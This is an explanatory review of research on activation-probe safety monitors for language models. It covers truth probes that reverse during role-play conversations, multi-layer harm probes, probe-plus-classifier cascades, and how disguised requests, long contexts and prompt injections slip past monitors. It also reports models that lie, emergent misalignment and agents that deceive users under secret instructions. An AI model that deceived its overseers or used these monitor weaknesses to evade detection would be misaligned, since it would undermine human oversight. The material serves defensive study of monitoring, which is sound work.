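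At different points in the list, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. They measured how well the averages matched the map using the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average vector for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours' vectors move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. By then, a two-dimensional plot of the average vectors looked like the grid.

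The new arrangement was clearer in deeper layers. When the researchers put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides of a ring, the two words' representations were still close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite at layer 26. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, however, the two strongest axes of variation still showed the normal week, and the new order appeared only on the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new order anyway, so the strongest structure in the activations need not be the one that determines the answer.

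Attention heads that copy information from the previous token may explain part of the effect. In the grid task, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so this copying would pull neighbours' averages together. Park and colleagues did find in a preliminary test that altering activations along the main axes affected the model's ability to predict valid neighbours. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use such representations flexibly.

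### Testing for truth during a conversation

A more worrying possibility for safety monitors is that the representation of a concept such as truth reverses during an ordinary conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with "yes" as the correct answer and half with "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one word. Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

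The researchers inserted each question at several points in a conversation and followed it once with "Yes" and once with "No". They read the activation at the answer token, which shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not give. A probe trained on the general facts scored each answer, and they summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

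The sum runs over all the questions in a set. If the correct answer to one question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5. If those scores become −1 and 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than correct ones overall.

The first test was an "opposite day" exchange, in which the user asks for the opposite of every correct answer and the model's scripted replies then include two false answers. A probe trained on questions without any earlier conversation separated correct from wrong answers well at the start. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed after the two false answers. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed.

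Like the probe that Jayabahu trained only on ally trials, this first probe may have learned the expected answer instead of the truth. The researchers therefore refitted it with general questions asked both without a conversation and after the opposite-day exchange. The labels matched the facts in both cases, so the probe could no longer rely on the expected answer. Refitting helps with the opposite-day inversion but may not help with others.

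### Topic facts reverse while general facts hold

Lampinen and colleagues then used the refitted probe on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same.

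The model's own answers changed in a similar way. These are its accuracies on each set of questions:

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
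| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is useful partly because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The stability of general facts may also be partly due to the choice of layer, because the researchers picked the layer where the probe did best on held-out general questions, including after these conversations.

Gemma had not written either conversation; the researchers replayed the scripts as if it had. When they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margin reversed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.

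Stories had much less effect. After the model had supposedly written, at the user's request, a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly moved. The margin moved somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious, but still far less than after the conversations. Repeated mention of a false idea is therefore not enough to explain the reversal, and it also seems to matter whether the model appears to be asserting the idea.

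A weaker reversal also occurred in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, while the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, the opposite-day exchange reversed the probes for both factual and ethical questions. The longer conversations weren't a useful test for that model because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

The effect of steering can also reverse. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the model would say "yes". Adding this direction made "yes" more likely on the chakras questions when there was no conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. The effect on the consciousness questions was about the same before and after that conversation, so steering that works in one long context may not work in another.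 This direction comes from a different token position than the truth probe's, so the experiment doesn't show that the representations behind the margin cause the model's answers.

### The reversal appears at every layer where truth is readable

Lampinen and colleagues could first read general facts reliably at around layers 24–26 of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers. They describe this as about a third of the way through the model, though it is closer to 40%. The reversal on topic questions was already present there and persisted through the later layers, though its strength varied.

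Reading more layers would therefore not fix probes trained on general facts, because averaging the scores from different layers or taking a vote would only combine scores that are wrong in the same direction. As with lying, adding labelled examples from the new context to the training data might help more.

This is different from the rotation within a single pass that Yang and colleagues observed when a model lied. They cite the conversation results as a reason to study what happens across layers, but the two experiments measure different things:

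| | Yang and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The layer, under an honest or a lying prompt | The point in the conversation |
| What they compare | Directions fitted separately for honest and lying runs | Scores from one fixed probe |
| What reverses | The direction separating true from false statements in general | The scores of answers about the conversation's topic |
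| Lower layers | Honest and lying directions still agree | Topic answers are reversed as soon as truth is readable |

The probe still read general facts correctly during the chakras conversation, so the change is better described as answers about chakras moving to the other side of the truth direction than as the whole direction turning around. In the opposite-day result with the first probe, general facts reversed too, which makes that result closer to the lying experiment. Some rotation across layers may still help produce the change over a conversation, but neither experiment tests this.

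### Has the belief, the role or the probe's meaning changed?

Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit role-play better than a change in what the model believes. The margin swings within a few turns when the model switches sides in an argument, and scripts that the model didn't write work about as well as its own replies. A lasting change in belief should be slower to undo. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras removed much of the shift, although the margin did not become positive again.

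However, taking on a role doesn't always change how a truth probe classifies a claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, and tested it on false claims that each character would have believed. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but its truth probe still classified these claims largely as false. The prompt did have a small selective effect, as the probe scored these claims as less false than other false claims on the same topics.

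The two results may differ partly because Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of a statement made by the user, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they attributed the statements to the model. The two studies also used different models. Perhaps more importantly, in the chakras script the model endorses the disputed ideas over several turns, while a prompt to be Darwin only describes who is speaking.

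Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models would defend a false claim when challenged. Llama models fine-tuned on a character's answers defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time. Training had a deeper effect when it produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly much more widely. A Llama model trained this way defended 56% of the false claims in its test, and the truth probe rated some harmful falsehoods as noticeably closer to true. A similar challenge after the chakras conversation would help show whether the model was only playing a part.

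The third possibility is that the probe no longer measures truth in the new context. It may track what the current speaker would assert, which matches the truth in ordinary exchanges but not when the model is playing a god. Role-play is then hard to tell apart from a change in what the probe measures, because the score would follow the role in either case.

Some results suggest that context can disturb the probe itself. After the model criticised its claims about chakras, the margin for general facts also fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a change of format can matter too. They trained a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B on plain text and applied it to statements formatted as chat messages. The probe did no better than chance at layers 24–30, but its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56. Using a deeper layer solved the problem there, but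 not in Gemma's conversations, where probes at deeper layers gave the same reversed answers.

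## What does a safety monitor lose by reading only one layer?

On average, a monitor that reads the best single layer of a model separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well as one that reads every layer. But when false alarms have to be rare, the single-layer monitor can miss noticeably more harmful requests. The difference depends on how the other monitor combines the layers, and some ways of combining them do worse than the best layer alone. Reading the remaining layers adds very little computation, so computation is seldom a reason to read only one.

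### Probes on one layer and on several

A linear probe on layer l estimates the probability that a text is harmful as:

p = sigmoid(w·h(l) + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The simplest way to read several layers is concatenation, which joins their activations end to end into one long vector. The probe then learns a separate set of weights for each layer:

p = sigmoid(w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(L)·h(L) + b)

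A probe with separate weights for each layer can detect a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. It can also use one layer to correct another. Suppose the score at layer 20 rises with both harm and chemistry vocabulary, while the score at layer 5 rises only with chemistry vocabulary. Subtracting the layer 5 score from the layer 20 score gives a cleaner measure of harm, even though layer 5 alone would be useless for detecting it. The probe can also subtract h(10) from h(11) to isolate what layer 11 added, whereas a probe that reads only layer 11 gets the running total.

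Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A probe on one layer with d entries therefore needs about 2d operations, and a probe on L layers needs 2Ld. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the cost for Gemma 3 27B using 46 layers and 4,096 entries:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, not 46, but even if the probe needed twice as many operations as the paper reports, it would need less than one ten-thousandth as many as the classifier.

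More elaborate probes take longer to run. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) timed several probes that read every layer and token of Llama 3.2 3B. The model alone took 26 milliseconds per prompt. Adding a probe that simply pooled the activations raised this to 30 milliseconds, and adding one that used attention to combine them raised it to 40. Running a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model before the main model brought the total to 123 milliseconds.

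When researchers train a probe on many layers, storing the activations can be a bigger problem than computing them. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations in and out of slower memory took far longer than recomputing them.

### How many attacks get past the probe

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reading more layers of Claude Sonnet 4 affected linear probes designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who try to get past a system's safeguards so that its developers can fix them. None of the probes' training data came from these red-teamers.

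Each probe used a threshold chosen to block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. An attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse, and the paper calls the benefit of reading several layers substantial.

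This is good evidence that the additional layers help, because all the probes were linear, however many layers they read. A probe on more layers has more weights, but extra weights alone wouldn't give it new information. If an added layer were just a linear function of the layers already read, a linear probe could compute nothing new from it, although training might find a good solution more easily. The result covers only one model and one category of harm.

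### A small average gain and a larger one at strict thresholds

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared probes on nine open models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They used prompts from seven safety benchmarks and read the activation at the last token of each prompt. For the one-layer baseline, they trained a linear probe at every layer and used validation data to choose the best one.

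One of their multi-layer probes combines the scores from these same linear probes:

p = sigmoid(a(1)·s(1) + a(2)·s(2) + … + a(L)·s(L) + c)

Here s(l) is the score at layer l, and a(l) is the weight the combined probe gives it. This is close to a controlled test of reading more layers, because the combined probe adds only a constant and one weight per layer.

They also tested two other ways of combining the layers. The class-average probe scores each layer's activation by its position along the line between the average safe and average unsafe activations. Geometry-Lite gives each layer three scores, one from the distance to the class averages, one from the distance to similar training prompts and one from the linear probe. It then summarises how these scores vary with depth.

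| Probe | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 3% false alarms | AUROC on an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Weighted linear scores, all layers | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite, all layers | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |
| Class averages, all layers | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |

The weighted scores raised the AUROC by only 0.013. But at a false-alarm rate of 3%, they would miss 359 out of 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 436 for the best single layer. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so it can hide a difference at the thresholds that matter. A 3% rate is still lenient compared with the 0.1% Cunningham and colleagues used, and the benefit could be larger or smaller at that stricter rate.

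The benefit also varied between models. In the Llama family, Geometry-Lite's advantage over the best single layer shrank from 0.022 in the smallest model to 0.006 in the largest. An operator of the 70-billion-parameter model might find a single layer, with an AUROC of 0.958, good enough. Size doesn't explain all the variation, though, since the advantage was also 0.022 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

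### What helps on unfamiliar prompts

For the last column of the table, Sim and Park trained each probe on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. The loss from reading one layer was larger in this test, at about 0.05. Some of this loss may come from choosing the wrong layer, because the layer that worked best on the six training benchmarks may not have been the best for the seventh. A monitor that reads every layer doesn't depend on that choice. The loss varied widely, with the weighted scores ahead by 0.013 on one benchmark and by 0.130 on another.

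The class-average probe is the clearest evidence that reading more layers isn't enough. It read every layer but did worse than the best single layer on familiar benchmarks. On unseen benchmarks, it matched the weighted scores and beat the best single layer in 46 of 63 model-benchmark combinations.

Sim and Park attribute this reversal to how closely each method fits its training data. In the later layers, the linear probes separated safe from unsafe training prompts about 2.6 times as clearly as the class averages did. On the three hardest benchmarks, however, the probes kept only 31% of their separation when the benchmark was new to them, while the class averages kept 92% of theirs. An operator who expects unfamiliar prompts may therefore gain more from scoring each layer with a less finely tuned method than from reading more layers.

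Sim and Park also tested which features of the scores across layers were useful. They divided Geometry-Lite's summaries into three groups:

- The level of the scores, such as how far they reach onto the unsafe side and at how many layers they stay there. These summaries alone gave an AUROC of 0.954.
- Movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next, which gave 0.900.
- The shape of the path, such as where it first crosses the boundary and how directly it reaches its end point, which gave 0.851.

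All three groups together gave 0.955, so movement and shape added almost nothing to the level. On the hardest unseen benchmarks, at a 5% false-alarm rate, adding movement to the level raised detection only from 29.8% to 30.4%. The full set of summaries caught 29.1%, while a version using only distances to the class averages caught 37.5%. For harmful prompts, a multi-layer monitor seems to benefit mainly from detecting the same sign of harm at many layers. Tracking how the representation moves, as Yang and colleagues did for lies, may matter more for other concepts.

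### Why layers are not independent witnesses

The residual stream carries most of what is present at layer 19 on to layer 20, so if the probe at one of these layers mistakes a question about medicine doses for a request to poison someone, the probe at the other probably will too. Averaging the scores of probes at ten layers would remove most of the error if their mistakes were unrelated, but it doesn't remove mistakes the probes share.

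Suppose that each of k probes has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two probes have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k scores then has an error variance of:

(1/k²) · (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The term kσ² comes from each probe's own error, and the other term comes from the overlap between pairs of errors. As k grows, the variance falls towards ρσ² but never below it.

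The figures below are invented. Harmful texts score 2 points higher on average than harmless ones at every layer. Within each class, the scores at any single layer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Monitor | Error variance | AUROC | Harmful texts caught at 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.00 | 0.92 | 55% |
| Average of ten layers, ρ = 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 63% |
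| Average of ten layers, ρ = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.996 | 97% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the gains are similar to those in Sim and Park's experiment, where AUROC also rose only slightly while detection rose by about 8 percentage points. The formula applies only to plain averages. A probe that learns its own weights can do better by subtracting an error that two layers share, as in the chemistry example.

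In the USENIX Security 2026 paper *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues reworded harmful prompts in 16 ways and recorded how often the probe at each layer still detected them. In two Qwen3 models, neighbouring layers responded to the rewordings very similarly, but layers further apart often differed. No kind of rewording was easy to detect at every layer, and the last layers largely missed some that the early layers detected well.

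They used these patterns to choose which layers to read. Starting with the layers where probes worked best, they added another only if its pattern of detections wasn't too similar to that of any layer already chosen. This left five to eight layers per model, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the best set with a second-best one lowered accuracy from 0.932 to 0.903, so the choice of layers matters somewhat, but the detector doesn't depend on one particular set.

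Sadeghi and Becker found similar accuracy at every depth for several concepts, but combining layers could still help. Two probes might each miss 10% of harmful texts. The second probe adds nothing if both miss the same texts, but if they have no misses in common, a monitor that flags a text whenever either probe does would catch every harmful text. It would also raise both probes' false alarms.

Reading more layers also can't correct a mistake that every layer makes, as in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations.

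### An eight-point gain with several possible causes

A much larger improvement appears in Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*. Their detector, SIREN, first trains a linear probe at each layer on activations averaged over all tokens. A penalty during training pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero, and SIREN keeps only the entries of the activation with the largest weights. It then multiplies the entries from each layer by:

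α(l) = (F(l) − F_min) / (F_max − F_min)

F(l) is the F1 score of the probe at layer l on validation data. The best layer gets a factor of 1, and the worst gets 0, so it drops out. SIREN then joins the remaining entries from all layers and passes them to a small neural network, which classifies the text.

On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes reached an average F1 score of about 79% over seven benchmarks, while SIREN reached 86.7%. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gain of about 8 points to combining layers. But some of it may come from SIREN's final classifier, which was nonlinear, while the single-layer probes were linear. Training the same kind of classifier on the best single layer would show how much. SIREN's layer weights contributed little. Weighting all layers equally lowered the score by only 1.3 points in the two smaller models where the researchers tested this.

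In Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN scored 85.7% when it used all of the roughly 32,700 activation entries and 84.0% when it used only 571. Harm can therefore be readable at many layers while taking up only a small part of each activation.

Jiao and colleagues also compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or harmful. On the same seven benchmarks, a guard model built from Qwen3-4B scored 83.4%, 3.3 points below SIREN. Jiao and colleagues argue that guard models make too little use of the evidence in their middle layers because they give their answer from the last one. However, fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it can train the lower layers to pass that evidence upwards. A probe on the last layer of an unaltered model doesn't have this advantage. SIREN's training data came from the same seven benchmarks, which may account for some of its lead.

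### How the monitor combines the layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro's results show how much the method of combination can matter. All their probes read every layer and token of Llama 3.2 3B, first summarising the tokens within each layer and then combining the layers. These are the results on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts:

| Method | What it reads | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | All layers and tokens | 73.5% |
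| Learned weights | All layers and tokens | 80.5% |
| Attention | All layers and tokens | 84.5% |
| MULI, an earlier method | The model's scores for the first word of its reply | 77.8% |

MULI did better than simple pooling, although it read only the model's output. A monitor can evidently lose more by combining the layers badly than by ignoring most of them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement from learned weights or attention came from reading several layers, because each method combined tokens the same way it combined layers.

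For toxic prompts that it identified correctly, the learned-weight probe spread its weight over layers 17 to 28. Meyoyan and Del Corro suggest that reading only one of these layers could discard evidence from its neighbours. But this spread is weak evidence of such a loss, because a probe can divide its weight between neighbouring layers that contain much the same information.

The largest of these comparisons involves AI agents that may deceive their users. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four types of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it should have known to be false. All four read the same six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

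The simplest type trains a separate linear probe at each of the six layers. To test an answer, the researchers add a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert each possible reply in turn. One reply would be a lie if the model had deceived the user, and the other would admit the deception. They then average the difference in scores over the layers:

score = average over l of [sigmoid(s(l) for the lie) − sigmoid(s(l) for the admission)]

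The average excludes any layer whose probe barely learns in training. None of the six layers was excluded, so all six had equal weight.

The researchers tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task. On most of the larger models, the four types of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, the average of six linear probes scored 0.89, while two probes that read the layers jointly scored 0.98.

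The joint probes' advantage may not come entirely from reading layers jointly instead of averaging separate scores. They also read many tokens where the linear probes read one, and they were far larger. The largest had about 8 million parameters, compared with 43,000 for the six linear probes together. A version that replaced each linear probe with a small neural network, but still averaged the layers and read one token, scored 0.94, so more flexible probes may explain roughly half of the gap. Since all four types read six layers, the comparison can't show how much a monitor would lose by reading only one.

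Liu and colleagues compared their multi-layer detector mainly with detectors of other kinds, so the differences in their results may not come from the number of layers. Their training data was also unusually easy to separate, since the harmful examples described explicit images and the harmless ones described cheerful scenes of home life. Probes could probably tell them apart by vocabulary, which may be why detection was already strong at the first layer of Qwen3-4B.

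The detector seems to have had trouble with less familiar text. On a benchmark of labelled posts and other short texts, the version for Qwen3-4B was 84.4% accurate, but flagging every text as harmful would have been about as accurate. The detector flagged 99.96% of the harmful texts, and 84.5% of everything it flagged was harmful, which implies that it also flagged nearly every harmless text. Its AUROC was only 0.60.

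### Adding a separate classifier

Adding a monitor that makes different mistakes can reduce error more than reading additional layers. If each layer's error has a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten layers reduces the variance to 0.82. Averaging two monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 reduces it to 0.70, if each monitor is as accurate as a single layer.

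Cunningham and colleagues tested this by combining their all-layer probe with a separate classifier, which they had fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They took a weighted average of the two scores before converting it to a probability:

z = α·z(probe) + (1 − α)·z(classifier)

Combining the probe with a classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining two classifiers helped much less. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. A likely reason is that the probe reads the activations of the answering model, while the classifiers process the text themselves.

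The probe already read every layer, so the classifier added something that reading more layers could not. The researchers chose α using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

Running the classifier on everything would give up most of the probe's cost advantage. In the version designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe therefore checks all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. For those, the final score is:

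z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute of an earlier one that ran a full classifier on every exchange. The second stage also helps reduce false alarms, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

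The evidence that this system is also harder to break is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Against an earlier two-stage system without a probe, they had found five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts outside the main testing programme also broke the earlier system more thoroughly than the programme's participants had, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such small counts.

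Combining monitors built on different models doesn't always help either. Jiao and colleagues combined SIREN detectors from four models in all 11 possible ways. The best combination scored 87.7%, one point more than the best detector alone, but seven of the 11 did worse than that detector. The detectors had all been trained on the same benchmarks, so they may have made many of the same mistakes despite reading different models.

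## What does a safety monitor lose by looking at only one moment?

A monitor that reads every layer can still miss a harmful exchange if it checks at the wrong time. The evidence may lie in the middle of a long prompt, or it may not exist until the model has written part of its answer. A monitor can check at four main points:

| When the monitor checks | What it can use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
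| Last token of the prompt | Whatever the model has carried to that position | Evidence that stayed at earlier positions |
| Every token of the prompt | All of the user's text | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| End of the answer | The prompt and the whole answer | The chance to stop the answer early |
| Throughout the answer | The prompt and the answer so far | Harm that only later text reveals |

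As *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out, an operator who checks only finished answers must either show the text before checking it, which can expose the user to harm, or hold it back, which delays every answer.

### Evidence that fades before the last token

Reading only the last token of the prompt takes little compute, because the model has already processed the user's text and the monitor scores just one activation. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this approach on three open models. Probes trained to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones caught about 95% of plain harmful requests they had not seen before. When the same requests were embedded in longer text designed to get past a model's safeguards, the probes caught between 64% and 87%, missing 696 across the three models.

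Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous prompts, but the probes already flagged 23–36% of harmless prompts written to resemble them. Larger probes didn't reliably help either. Widening the probe's internal bottleneck from 64 to 1,024 dimensions raised detection by about 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, hardly changed it in Mistral-7B and lowered it by about 8 points in OLMo3-7B.

Doda then applied the same probes at every token. In 279 of the 696 missed cases, Doda could locate the original request within the longer text, and the probes detected it there every time. But the probes also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless test prompt, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. In Llama, the harmless prompts scored 0.229 on average at the last token, but their highest scores averaged 0.998. A monitor that used the highest score across all tokens would have caught every disguised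 request, but it would also have flagged every harmless prompt.

Each additional token a probe checks is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 63% of harmless 100-token prompts. Doda's probes were also trained only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may not measure the same thing.

To use the whole sequence without relying on one high score, Doda built a trajectory model. It compresses each activation in the user's text to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moving between a few unseen states (two in this case), each of which tends to produce certain values. The score compares how well the two models explain a new prompt z with T tokens:

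score = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

Dividing by T prevents a long prompt from getting a high score through length alone. The trajectory model found 652 of the 696 missed requests and also raised fewer false alarms:

| Model | Disguised requests caught, last token | Disguised requests caught, trajectory | False alarms, last token | False alarms, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
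| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model reads more positions, but it also uses a different classifier and compresses the activations in a way that preserves more of the difference between missed requests and harmless prompts. These other changes may account for some of the improvement. Fitting the same kind of model to the last token alone would show how much the other positions add. Doda presents the trajectory model as a way to diagnose the probes' failures, not as a finished monitor, and did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

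### Probes trained on short texts fail on long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe reads one middle layer at every token of the prompt and combines the results into one score. The researchers trained most of the probes on short texts, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by large amounts of code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

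| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, with long training texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

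Averaging the scores of all tokens fails on long prompts because the harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens scoring 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but about −0.99 in a 100,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more common, as in Doda's experiment.

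The researchers' remedy was to average over short windows and take the highest average. For a ten-token window ending at token t, the average is:

window score(t) = (α(t−9)·v(t−9) + … + α(t)·v(t)) / (α(t−9) + … + α(t))

Here v is a token's score and α is a positive weight that the probe computes from the activation. A short harmful passage now has to outweigh at most nine other tokens, however long the prompt is. Training on long texts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, mostly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

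The window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but these experiments covered prompts and not answers.

### A probe can learn the moment instead of the concept

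A probe that checks a conversation at many points may learn to recognise which point it is checking rather than whether harm is present. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found this in probes meant to raise an alarm when an AI agent has just read a prompt injection, which is text in an email, file or web page that tells the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. The probes read the last token before the agent acts.

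In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing only positions and lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00.

For a harder test, the researchers compared each attack with harmless cases at the same moment. A "clean twin" is the same point in a run without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The researchers then added such cases to the training data. These are median results for six open models, in applications the probes had seen during training:

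| Harmless case | Flagged by the standard probe | Flagged by a new classifier, same data | Flagged by the new classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Ordinary instruction to a person | 90% | 81% | 33% |

The last two columns use the same type of classifier, so the difference between them comes from the training data. If 1% of documents and other tool outputs contained attacks, replacing the standard probe would reduce slower second checks from about 315,000 to 74,000 per million outputs at the default threshold.

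The matched examples helped less in new applications. False alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probe caught only 58% of injections without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of each new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the new probe caught 74%. A strict threshold already avoids flagging most clean twins, so the matched examples can help less.

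### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Even a perfect reading of the prompt can't establish what the model will write. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The datasets the prompts came from labelled about half of them malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful answer, only 18 did so for all seven. The gap between labels and answers is partly due to how the datasets defined "malicious", which included many attempts to override a model's instructions that did not ask for anything dangerous.

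The researchers then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with complete answers. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.04 for guessing on this data and 1 for a perfect classifier. The best classifier scored 0.885 with the answer but 0.052 on the prompt alone. The others scored 0.65–0.71 with the answer and 0.38–0.51 without it. This comparison may understate how much can be detected from the prompt, since a classifier trained only on prompts might do better.

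The classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final scores after the first 30% of the answer. But Mishra and colleagues scored the answers at fixed points and didn't run a monitor that stops at its first alarm, so the results don't show how many false alarms repeated checks would cause.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two ways of checking both sides of a conversation. Their older system used one classifier for the prompt and another that monitored the answer without access to the prompt. Some attacks got past it because neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. The newer exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then monitors the answer while still having access to the prompt.

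Red-teamers found 13 serious failures of the older system in 695,000 queries, and 2 of the exchange classifier in 226,000. The exchange classifier therefore failed about half as often per query, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce 4.2 failures on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got detailed answers to all eight test questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Red-teamers found four such attacks on the older system, in 27 hours on average.

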